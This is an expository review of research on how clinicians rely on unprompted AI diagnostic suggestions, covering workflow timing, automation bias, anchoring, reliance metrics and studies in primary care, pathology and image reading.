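# Clinician reliance on unprompted AI suggestions before an independent diagnosis

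## Where AI suggestions enter the diagnostic process

Programmers have written software to help with medical diagnosis since the 1970s. For most of that time, a doctor had to open the program and type in the findings to get a result. Much current software instead processes the patient's record, an image or the conversation in the room, and displays a possible diagnosis without a request from the clinician. This is called an unprompted suggestion, or proactive output. A requested suggestion appears only after the clinician asks for it.

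Interest in such software comes from the hope that it will reduce diagnostic errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites one estimate that these errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients in the United States each year, and another that about 795,000 people there die or are permanently disabled by them annually. Sánchez also says this hope assumes that an accurate model makes an accurate clinician. Whether it does depends partly on what the clinician already thought when the suggestion arrived. Her judgement was independent if she formed a diagnosis, and ideally wrote it down, before seeing any AI output on the case. If she saw the output first, it may be impossible to tell afterwards what she would have thought without it.

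### A diagnosis in four steps

For example, a 52-year-old man might see his general practitioner (GP) about pain on one side of his chest. The pain began after he moved some furniture and gets worse when he breathes in. He had a knee operation three weeks ago, which is in his record, but he doesn't think to mention it. He probably has a strained muscle, but he could have a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous condition in which a blood clot lodges in the arteries of the lung.

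The GP forms her first hypotheses almost at once. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts studies from the 1970s in which physicians thought aloud while they dealt with standardized patients, people trained to play a case. The physicians formed one or a few hypotheses early on, then looked for information to confirm or refute them. Medical students did the same, but the experts' hypotheses were better. A suggestion at this point therefore acts on the quality of the GP's hypotheses, which separates good diagnosticians from poor ones. If the screen lists pulmonary embolism, she may test an idea that would not have occurred to her, whereas muscle strain would give her one more reason to stop looking.

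Next she gathers information, guided by her first ideas. If she suspects a strain, she presses on the ribs and asks which movements hurt. If she suspects an embolism, she asks about recent surgery and earlier clots, counts the pulse, and perhaps orders a D-dimer, a blood test that helps to rule clots out. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) argue in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* that doctors form their first hypotheses within seconds of the start of the encounter, and that these determine both what they ask and how they interpret the answers. At this stage, software can suggest a question instead of a diagnosis, such as whether the patient has had an operation lately.

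The GP then weighs her findings. A GP who expects a strain would attribute a pulse of 105 to pain and nervousness about doctors, whereas one who suspects a clot would treat it as a warning. Kostopoulou and colleagues note that physicians may "normalise" an abnormal finding that does not fit their hypothesis. *Transforming clinical reasoning* describes the ideal as Bayesian, with each new finding raising or lowering the probability of each candidate diagnosis, but adds that clinicians seldom do the calculation. The GP can treat an AI suggestion as one more finding. But if the software worked from the same pulse and the same record, its output largely restates evidence she already has, and she can easily count that evidence twice.

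Finally she commits. She writes down muscular pain and sends him home with painkillers, or she sends him for a scan. A suggestion that arrives now has to reopen a question she has closed, and Kostopoulou and colleagues expect doctors to be less open to advice once they have settled on a way of seeing the problem. Embolism is a disease that doctors often reach late: van Maanen, Trinks-Roerdink and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic delay in pulmonary embolism*, pooled 12 studies and arrived at a mean delay of 6.3 days. (In practice the steps loop. A negative test sends the GP back to her hypotheses, and a suggestion can catch her on the second round as well as the first.)

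### The channels

In mammography and colonoscopy, software marks suspicious areas on the image. Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, often print a computer's reading above the trace, so the doctor can read it before looking at the trace itself. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong readings of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

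Deterioration alerts use vital signs and laboratory results to calculate a patient's risk of a condition such as sepsis, and notify staff when the risk passes a threshold. Other programs list possible diagnoses in the health record. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians had access to such a list. They chose a diagnosis from it in 84.2% of visits, and the top entry in 60.9%. These figures measure agreement with the list, but not how often the clinicians would have reached the same diagnosis without it.

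The newest channel is an assistant that listens to the consultation. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one with 13 family physicians and simulated patients who answered by voice. It transcribed the conversation and showed a changing display of likely diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider, which the physician could ignore. Many listening tools were first used for note-taking, but Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, observe that these tools increasingly recommend tests and treatment steps as well.

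### Why designers do not wait for the question

If a doctor has to open a diagnostic tool herself, she must first notice that she needs it. A GP who is sure her patient has pulled a muscle has no reason to consult one. Kostopoulou and colleagues make this argument for automatic suggestions and support it with a trial of Isabel, a web program that listed diagnoses to consider after doctors typed in a patient's features in their own words. They report that junior doctors sought and examined its advice only around 2% of the time.

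The figure has more than one cause. It comes from *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, for which Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006) followed junior doctors in four hospital children's units outside London for five months.

| Stage | Number | Share of eligible children |
|---|---|---|
| Children seen | 8,995 | |
| Children with medical problems (eligible) | 6,903 | 100% |
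| Attempts to open Isabel | 595 | 8.6% |
| Successful log-ins | 226 | 3.3% |
| Episodes with usable data | 177 | 2.6% |

The "around 2%" figure comes from the 177 episodes, which are 2.0% of all the children seen. It may be too high, because in 52 of them the logs hold only the entry screen, so the doctor may never have read the advice. But doctors tried to use Isabel more than three times as often as they succeeded, and missing passwords, slow connections and a shortage of computers account for much of the gap. Under the protocol, they were also supposed to use Isabel only when they felt unsure, and nobody knows how often they did. So the 2% shows how rarely busy doctors read advice they have to fetch, and it is weak evidence that doctors fail to notice their own uncertainty.

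The same trial gives more direct evidence of how well doctors know when advice helps them. Doctors rated how useful each consultation had been for managing the patient, and their ratings correlated only loosely (0.28) with the measured improvement in their diagnostic work. An expert panel judged 47 of 104 workups unsafe because they left out a diagnosis any safe assessment should include, but the number fell to 34 after the doctors consulted Isabel. Ramnarayan and colleagues conclude that using Isabel in every case might be more beneficial than using it on demand, though they also see reasons to target uncertain cases.

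Hunton and colleagues have a more favourable view, citing past work in which clinicians were "generally accurate" at spotting problems at or beyond the limits of their expertise. The two positions are compatible, because a doctor can be good at recognising cases that feel hard and still miss the difficulty in one that feels easy, as with the man with the chest pain. Unprompted suggestions are meant to help such patients, but clinicians also receive them in every case they would have diagnosed correctly on their own.

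### Who starts the exchange, and when the output appears

People often confuse who starts the exchange, the software or the clinician, with when the output appears. Unprompted suggestions don't always come early. Software can display its answer unasked after the clinician has finished, and a clinician can ask for help before meeting the patient. Each cell of the table below gives an example, and those that name no study are illustrations.

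| When the output appears | Unprompted | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Before information gathering | The list that Kostopoulou and colleagues showed GPs before their first question | A GP types the patient's age and complaint into a chatbot before calling him in |
| Concurrently | The listening assistant in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues | A radiologist presses a key to see the software's marks while reading a scan |
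| After a recorded diagnosis | The list that Kostopoulou and colleagues showed other GPs once they had entered a diagnosis | Isabel in the trial by Ramnarayan and colleagues |
| Only on disagreement | A prescribing alert that appears when a doctor's order conflicts with the software's rules | A doctor submits her diagnosis for checking and sees output only if the software's answer differs |

The upper two rows are AI-first workflows, in which the clinician sees the output before she commits to a diagnosis. In a concurrent display, the output appears together with the clinical information or the image. In an AI-second workflow, she commits to a provisional diagnosis and then sees the output. Display on disagreement is a variant of AI-second that shows the output only when it differs from her diagnosis, so a clinician who gets no alert may assume that the output matches her diagnosis.

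Most experiments don't vary both when suggestions appear and whether clinicians have to ask for them. Kostopoulou and colleagues moved the list from the start of the consultation to the end, but it was unprompted both times. Cusacovich and colleagues compared an assistant with no assistant, so their study falls within a single cell of the table. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, an earlier study of Isabel, 76 clinicians and students recorded their decisions on simulated cases before and after consulting the program. The protocol set when they consulted it, so the study didn't test whether they would have chosen to. The hospital trial's place in the table is partly an artefact of its design, because Ramnarayan and colleagues made doctors enter their own diagnosis first. Ordinary use of Isabel did not require this, and many of the doctors found it cumbersome. If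 a comparison across studies finds that an early list that appears by itself does better than a late one that doctors must open, that result alone can't show whether the timing or the initiative made the difference.

### Who frames the case

Whether the clinician asks for a suggestion may also matter because asking requires her to summarise the case. To ask a chatbot about the man with chest pain, the GP has to write something like "52, one-sided pain on breathing in, pulse 105, knee surgery three weeks ago". Medical educators call such a summary a problem representation. Writing it forces her to choose the features that distinguish one diagnosis from another, and she may well think of an embolism before she presses enter. Hunton and colleagues argue that tools which draw on the existing record, or on a recording of the visit, spare clinicians this work. The clinician then receives a recommendation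 without having wrestled with what is uncertain in the case, which they say might "short-circuit" the critical thinking she would otherwise do. They acknowledge that clinicians could in principle use the saved effort to examine the output more carefully.

Hunton and colleagues offer no data for this argument, and it has a serious rival. Kostopoulou and colleagues treat the doctor's own framing as a source of error, since what she types may already lean towards the hypothesis she favours. A GP convinced of a muscle strain would leave out the knee operation, so the chatbot could not take it into account, whereas a tool that used the record would have that information from the start. Hunton and colleagues concede that a typed summary can hide context, but say that raw histories don't separate the important details from the rest. A study could test which effect is larger by showing all clinicians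 the same suggestion and having a random half write their own summary of the case first.

### Errors, anchoring and reliance

*Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Under a fuller definition, the clinician accepts automated output instead of searching for evidence and weighing it herself. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation, an effect reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal.

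Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician acts on a wrong suggestion, as when the GP sends her patient home because the screen showed "muscle strain". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* counts this as a commission error only if she had information to the contrary, which here would be the patient's pulse and operation. In an omission error, she misses something because the system did not flag it. Omission errors are easy to overlook because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards, but they can be common. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants with no software. The experiment tested prescribing, not diagnosis, but the same mechanism applies readily enough to a scan that the software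 has left unmarked.

Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgement, and it can occur without AI. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits by American veterans who had heart failure and arrived short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, a triage nurse had mentioned heart failure in the reason for the visit before any physician saw the patient. After adjustment for differences between the patients, physicians tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of those visits, compared with 13.4% of the others, and when they did test, they started about 15 minutes later. Yet embolism was found within 30 days about equally often in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%), so the note doesn't seem to have been a useful guide to the risk. Ly and colleagues can't rule out that patients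 influenced both the nurse and the physician by describing their symptoms as their existing heart problem. Still, an AI suggestion at the top of a record would appear in the same place as the nurse's note. Anchoring and automation bias both predict that a clinician would follow such a suggestion, so distinguishing them takes a carefully designed study.

Trust, the clinician's attitude towards the system, is also distinct from reliance, which is what she does with its suggestions. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, physicians rated the assistant 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.46 for satisfaction, both closely related to trust. To assess behaviour, the researchers looked at consultations in which the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong. When physicians could see that suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51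 consultations. The software also ran hidden in the background of the unassisted consultations, and physicians matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 of those without seeing it, since doctors and software often make the same mistakes on misleading cases. Only the difference between the two rates could reflect reliance, and with so few consultations it might be due to chance.

Clinicians over-rely on AI when they follow a wrong suggestion but would have been right without it, and under-rely on it when they reject a correct suggestion and their own answer is wrong. Identifying either error requires knowing what the clinician would have concluded alone, which nobody records in an AI-first workflow.

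## How accuracy, reliance and trust are measured

In an invented example, a clinician working alone records a diagnosis for each of 100 cases, the software diagnoses the same 100, and an expert panel supplies the correct diagnoses. Each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the clinician was right and whether the software was right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right alone | 60 | 10 |
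| Clinician wrong alone | 20 | 10 |

Out of 100 cases, the clinician working alone gets 70 right and the AI gets 80 right. Relying on the AI affects accuracy only in the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right. Adopting the AI's answer corrects a mistake in 20 of those cases and creates one in the other 10.

Suppose two clinicians with this same record, Dr A and Dr B, see the AI's answers. Both keep the 60 answers they share with the AI, and neither gains anything on cases where the clinician and the AI are both wrong.

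| | Dr A | Dr B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the AI's answer when only the AI is right | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Adopts the AI's answer when only she is right | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 45% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 60 + 15 + 6 = 81% | 60 + 11 + 10 = 81% |

Dr A and Dr B would look equal in a trial that reported only final accuracy. But if an update made the software wrong in 10 of the 60 cases that everyone used to get right, and their habits stayed the same, Dr B would still score 81% while Dr A would drop to 77%. With enough errors of this kind, Dr A would do better without the software. Both doctors fall well short of 90%, the score of someone who always chose correctly when either their own diagnosis or the AI's was right. Before the update, copying the AI every time would have scored 80%.

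The over-reliance rate also depends on the denominator. Dr A's four errors are 40% of the cases in which she could have over-relied, but only 4% of all her cases. Researchers report both rates, sometimes under the same name.

### Weight of advice

A clinician either adopts a named diagnosis or doesn't, but she can move part of the way towards a number. For numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice:

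weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, her weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it entirely.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes some problems with the formula. The weight is undefined if her first estimate was already 40%, the same as the advice. If she reacts against the advice and drops to 10%, the weight is −0.5, and if she overshoots to 60%, it is 2. Some researchers clip such values to 0 or 1. Rosbach and colleagues instead divide the distance she moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. A drop to 10% would score 10 / (10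 + 30) = 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way toward the advice.

No single weight is correct. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that people should generally move their estimates about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice, but on average move them only about 30% of the way. They also cite a study in which GPs assessing cancer risk with an AI had a mean weight of about 0.54. But an average of 0.5 could come from someone who always moves halfway, or from someone who adopts the good half of the advice and ignores the rest.

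### Ranked lists, confidence and thresholds

Diagnoses usually come as a list, so researchers have to decide what counts as correct. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the list is correct, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which any of the first three is. The choice of measure can change the result. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), the diagnostic system AMIE had a top-1 accuracy of 91%, compared with 77% for primary care physicians. AMIE's top-3 accuracy was 98%, and the gap between it and the physicians was smaller.

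In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors gave diagnoses before and after seeing AMIE's answer. Among fellows, who are training in a subspecialty, top-1 accuracy rose from 78% to 86%. Among the more junior residents, top-1 accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, while top-3 accuracy rose from 96% to 97%. The one-point differences could easily be chance, but they show how the same doctors can look slightly worse or slightly better depending on the measure.

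Top-3 accuracy can also conceal over-reliance. A GP who reached the right diagnosis on her own can put the AI's wrong one first, move hers to second place and still get full credit. The change could harm her patient, since a doctor who ranks muscle strain above pulmonary embolism might not order the scan.

Calibration measures how closely a clinician's confidence matches how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of the diagnoses she calls 80% certain are correct. An AI suggestion can improve her accuracy but worsen her calibration if it raises her confidence more than her accuracy.

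In image reading, measured accuracy also depends on the reader's decision threshold, or how suspicious a scan must look before she acts on it. She can raise her sensitivity, the share of diseased patients she flags, simply by flagging more people. For example, a radiologist working alone might flag 80 of 100 scans with cancer and 50 of 1,000 scans without. With AI, she flags 90 of the scans with cancer and 114 of those without. Her sensitivity has risen by 10 points, but under the usual statistical model, in which the suspiciousness of healthy and diseased scans follows two bell curves of equal width, she could have got the same result alone by lowering her threshold. If she had flagged 90 cancers and still only 50 healthy scans, the AI would have helped her tell them apart. To separate these effects, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under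 that curve measures how well she distinguishes the two kinds of scan, wherever she sets her threshold.

### When nobody recorded a first answer

In an AI-first workflow, nobody knows which row of the four-way table a case belongs in. If the screen wrongly shows "muscle strain" and the GP writes the same, she may have suspected an embolism until she saw the suggestion, or she may have settled on a strain as soon as the patient mentioned the furniture.

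One solution is to hide the suggestion in a random share of cases, as Cusacovich and colleagues did. Here is an invented example, with 100 wrong suggestions in each group:

| Clinician's diagnosis | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 28 |
| Same as the wrong suggestion | 30 | 50 |
| Wrong in some other way | 30 | 22 |

The display accounts for only 20 of the clinicians who gave the software's wrong answer, because the hidden group indicates that another 30 would have given it anyway. Without that group, half the clinicians would appear to have followed the software into error. The number of right answers fell by 12, so over-reliance accounts for 12 of the 20. The other 8 clinicians swapped one wrong diagnosis for another. The estimated rate of over-reliance is therefore 12 out of the 40 who would have been right, or 30%.

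This calculation assumes that no clinician rejects a diagnosis because the software suggested it. If some do, out of distrust, they cancel out some of those who adopt the suggestion. The method also gives only a group average, so it can't identify which clinicians over-relied. If the assistant listens to the consultation, a visible suggestion may change what the doctor asks, and so what the software suggests next, in which case the two groups no longer see quite the same suggestions.

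Experimenters can instead ask every clinician for an initial diagnosis and compare it with the one she gives after seeing the AI's suggestion. But writing down an initial diagnosis might make her think harder about the case, or make her more reluctant to change her mind. The experiment then measures reliance among clinicians who have already committed to an answer, which may be a poor guide to what they do when the suggestion is on the screen from the start. Experimenters could check for this effect by asking only a random half for an initial diagnosis. They could also leave a long gap between the two diagnoses so that clinicians have time to forget the first, but their judgement may change over that time.

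### Tumour cells, with and without AI

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 participants to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first without AI and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of a pathology staff. In each round, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector whose estimates were accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

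Estimates of how much tumour a sample contains matter because some genetic tests work only if there is enough. Direct DNA sequencing needs 25%, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below that threshold. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert's first estimate, made without the AI, was right, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both wrong.

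The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But in 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, experts moved across the 25% line to the same side as the AI's estimate. These changes corrected 29 wrong classifications but made 38 correct ones wrong.

The 38 cases are 7% of all 560 AI-aided estimates, and this automation bias rate is similar to the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in their review. But the 560 include estimates in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher, perhaps much higher, among the cases in which over-reliance was possible.

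Chance can inflate the count of automation bias. No group repeated the task without AI, so nobody knows how many estimates would have crossed the 25% threshold anyway. An expert who estimates 23% at first and 27% two weeks later has barely changed her mind, but if the AI's estimate was wrongly above 25%, her change counts as automation bias.

The same gap in the design affects the evidence for anchoring. On Rosbach and colleagues' 0-to-1 index of movement towards the advice, the experts averaged 0.51. In a statistical model that predicted the second estimate from the first estimate and the AI's, the expert's own estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. The researchers interpret this as moderate anchoring. They are probably right that the AI had some influence, but the size of that influence is uncertain. An expert who ignored the AI but wavered in her own judgement would score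 above zero on the index. The AI's estimate could also help to predict her second estimate without influencing it, because both partly reflect the true value.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in 280 estimates both with and without a countdown. In those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The index of reliance also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 across all AI-aided estimates and from 0.58 to 0.65 within the automation bias cases. With 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference in error size could be due to chance. A countdown on each image also differs from a pathologist's real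 time pressure, which comes from the number of samples waiting, as the researchers acknowledge.

Experts shifted their answers less towards the AI's if they were more experienced or had been more confident working without it. Those who felt confident while using the AI shifted more, but this may be because agreeing with it reassured them.

### Beliefs before and after advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, collected both answers in one sitting. The participants were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years in Wuhan, China, though the authors often call them physicians. Each of the 15 questions described a patient and asked which of five medicines was correct, so the decisions were not quite diagnoses. The advice came from GPT-4o, which got 73.4% of the full question bank right. The students averaged 61.7% on a separate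 set of ten questions.

For each question, students first divided 100 percentage points among the five options and predicted how much more concentrated their answers would become after the advice. They then saw the advice and divided the points again. Khanna and colleagues paid students using a scoring rule that gave them the highest expected earnings if they reported their true beliefs.

To measure confidence, the researchers squared the five probabilities and added them up. The result is 0.2 if a student spreads the probability evenly and 1 if she puts it all on one option. They measured trust before the advice by how much of the gap between her current confidence and complete certainty a student expected to close. If she starts at 0.2 and expects to reach 0.68, she expects to close 0.48 of the remaining 0.8, so her trust score is 0.6.

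For reliance, they worked backwards from how much she actually moved. If the AI is right with probability m, and equally likely to name any of the four other options when it is wrong, its recommendation should multiply the odds on that option by 4m / (1 − m). At 73% accuracy, the multiplier is about 10.8. A student who gave the recommended drug a 30% chance should therefore end at about 82%. If she goes to 90% instead, she has multiplied the odds by 21, as if the AI were right 84% of the time. (Khanna and colleagues' own illustration, a move from 30% to 85%, implies an accuracy of about 77% on their formula, not the 85% they give.)

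Half the students also saw the AI's reasons for its recommendation.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Implied AI accuracy, no explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Implied AI accuracy, with explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| Final probability on the right drug, no explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Final probability on the right drug, with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |

On average, students treated the AI as more accurate than it was, and explanations strengthened this tendency. Explanations helped by 6.3 points when the AI was right and hurt by 4.9 when it was wrong. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the same study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, puts these effects at 4.3 and 4.6 points, so their exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. Showing percentages for the AI's top two choices, which might have encouraged doubt, didn't remove the harm. When the AI was wrong, explanations hurt by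 6.6 points in that format and by 3.1 when the AI named only one drug.

Because the students had recorded their first answers, the researchers could separate the cells of the four-way table. Students who initially favoured the right drug but received a wrong AI recommendation ended with an average of 35.7% on the right drug without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Those who were initially wrong and received a correct recommendation ended with 74.6% and 88.4%, respectively. Both shifts were large. The students also finished poorly calibrated. When the AI gave a wrong recommendation with an explanation, their average confidence score was 0.886, roughly the score for putting 94% on a single option.

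The estimates of implied accuracy depend on the assumption that the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong drugs. GPT-4o's mistakes probably cluster on the same wrong answers that tempt students. If so, the formula overstates how strongly GPT-4o's agreement supports a student's hunch, and the study may understate over-reliance in such cases.

### Stated trust and actual judgement

A trust questionnaire gives one score per person, but good reliance means following the software in the cases where it is right and not in the others. If a list of suggested diagnoses contains the right one half the time, a doctor who puts its accuracy at 50% is perfectly calibrated on average, but she could still follow it only in the cases where it is wrong.

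Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, studied 20 physicians in a Japanese hospital department that specialises in difficult diagnoses. Each physician read 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that half the lists contained the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the AI's list contained it.

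| Physician's judgement | Diagnosis on the list | Diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| "It is on the list" | 87 | 64 |
| "It is not on the list" | 13 | 36 |

Participants were right in 123 of 200 judgements (61.5%), when saying "yes" every time would have scored 50%. They mainly struggled to notice when the list lacked the diagnosis, and said it was there in 64 of those 100 cases. At the end, they typically estimated the lists' accuracy at 72.5%. This stated trust was close to the 75.5% of cases in which they had said "yes", but both figures were far above the lists' actual accuracy of 50%.

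In the other group, which had not judged the lists case by case, the typical answer was 45%, much closer to the truth. The difference between the groups might be due to chance (P = 0.12), but asking people to evaluate an AI could change how much they trust it, perhaps because they look harder for reasons to believe its list.

The extra question did not improve diagnosis. Physicians who answered it got 41.5% of cases right, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who answered it made the correct diagnosis in 54.5% of cases where they had judged the list correctly and in 20.8% of cases where they had not. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that better judgement of the AI might lead to better diagnosis. But knowing the diagnosis could easily be what improves judgement of the AI, since a doctor who already knows that the patient has shingles only needs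 to look for shingles on the list.

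## How an early suggestion changes a clinician's reasoning

Suppose the GP's screen shows "muscle strain" before she has examined the man with chest pain, and she sends him home with painkillers. The suggestion may have anchored her, so that she gave later findings too little weight. It may have led her to ask fewer questions or explain away his fast pulse, or only made her more confident of a strain she already suspected. A list that included pulmonary embolism could instead have helped her by raising a diagnosis she hadn't considered.

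Researchers can't tell from the final diagnosis which of these happened, so they have recorded what clinicians ask for, where they look, how sure they feel and what they say while they think.

### Adding a diagnosis the clinician lacked

The hospital trial of Isabel, a diagnostic program, gives fairly direct evidence that suggestions can lead doctors to add diagnoses they had missed. Fewer workups left out an essential diagnosis after doctors consulted the program, so at least some doctors must have added one. However, these doctors had asked for the program's list, so the trial did not test unprompted suggestions.

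The evidence on unprompted lists is less direct. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of the notes that GPs made in Kostopoulou's simulated consultations. GPs without a list mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis, whereas those who saw a list at the start also recorded observations about other possibilities. The paper also cites a study by Sibbald and colleagues in which early suggestions improved accuracy by leading physicians to consider more diagnoses. It is reasonable to infer that early lists help in this way, though doctors' notes may not include everything they considered.

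Kourtidis and colleagues looked for the mechanism in three online experiments. In the first, 194 family physicians in England each read two short cases, one about chest pain and the other about breathlessness. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In one case, they then saw a list of possible diagnoses (18 for one case, 23 for the other) and couldn't move on for 10 seconds. Finally, everyone received further findings that fitted the obvious diagnosis but also some others.

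Physicians changed their diagnosis, by switching or by adding another, in 50.0% of the cases with a list and 46.9% of those without. Their certainty about the first diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with a list and 0.72 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, and the design may have hidden one. Physicians who saw the list in their first case changed their minds more often across both cases, so the list may have made them more cautious in the case without it. Some physicians also complained that the lists were long and confusing.

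In all three experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues, physicians wrote down a diagnosis before they saw any list. The lists came before most of the information, but too late to influence the first hypothesis. The experiments are therefore AI-second, and they test how a list affects an idea the doctor already holds. Kostopoulou's GPs, by contrast, saw their lists before asking any questions.

### Growing surer of one's own idea

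The second experiment, with 248 physicians, used new cases and cut the list to 12 diagnoses. After giving a first diagnosis, physicians could request up to seven more items of information and rate how far each one supported that diagnosis. The researchers had written these items to be uninformative. Everyone diagnosed the first case without a list and the second with one. Physicians changed their first diagnosis in 19% of cases without the list and 15% with it. The researchers had expected the opposite, though the difference could be due to chance.

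Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that the list reassured physicians because it usually contained the diagnosis they had just written down. For the third experiment, they recruited new physicians, gave them one case each, and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. They then compared the physicians from both experiments who had started with that diagnosis.

| | No list | List with the likeliest diagnosis | List without it |
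|---|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 200 | 191 | 190 |
| Position of the case | First of two | Second of two | Only case |
| Changed the first diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| Rise in certainty (0–10 scale) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Items of information requested | 4.12 | 4.38 | 4.42 |
| Rated support for the first diagnosis (0–10) | 5.50 | 5.90 | 5.57 |

Physicians changed their minds about half as often when the list contained their own diagnosis as when it didn't, a significant difference. Certainty and rated support did not differ significantly between the two lists. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that doctors may use a list to validate their first idea when it is supposed to make them question it.

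The order of the cases could also explain the difference. Physicians in the middle column had already worked through one case in which the extra information didn't help. They may have expected no more from it the second time and kept their first answer. Physicians in the two outer columns were on their first case, and they changed their minds about equally often whether or not they saw a list. So the idea that a matching suggestion reassures physicians remains a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could randomly include or omit the physician's own diagnosis and keep everything else the same, including the order of the cases.

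The physicians' initial certainty predicted their behaviour much more consistently than the lists did. Each extra point of certainty was associated with about 20% lower odds of changing the diagnosis in the first experiment and 32% lower odds in the second. More certain physicians also requested less information and named fewer alternatives. Kourtidis and colleagues conclude that interventions should curb early confidence. But the experiments measured certainty and did not manipulate it, and a doctor who is sure because the case is clear has good reason to stop looking. Average certainty was also only about 6 out of 10, so there was little overconfidence for the lists to reduce.

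### Reading ambiguous findings as support

In the second experiment, physicians rated the extra information as more supportive of their first diagnosis when they had seen a list (5.82 versus 5.46). The difference was significant, but here too the list always came with the second case. In the third experiment, neither comparison showed a significant difference in these ratings.

The ratings were again closely tied to certainty, with about half a point more perceived support for each extra point of certainty. The supposedly neutral findings weren't entirely neutral. For example, a doctor who suspects irritable bowel syndrome can fairly count the absence of blood in the stool as mild support, while one who suspects colorectal cancer can't. In the cases without a list, physicians' average ratings were 7.29 for irritable bowel syndrome and 3.16 for colorectal cancer. Some of that gap probably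 reflects sound reasoning, though confident doctors may also have bent the findings to fit their diagnosis.

These experiments provide decent evidence that doctors interpret findings in light of what they already believe, but very little evidence that an on-screen suggestion causes them to do so.

### Looking in fewer places

Kourtidis and colleagues found no sign that a suggestion also narrows the search for information. Physicians in the second experiment requested slightly more items with a list (4.37) than without one (4.16), a difference that could be due to chance. In image reading, researchers can observe the search directly by tracking the reader's eyes.

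In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) studied 47 non-radiologists searching images with and without computer marks. When marks were present, the observers spent much more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the image, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*. They found more of the marked targets but missed enough of the unmarked ones to cancel the gain. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) similarly found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass outside the computer's mark.

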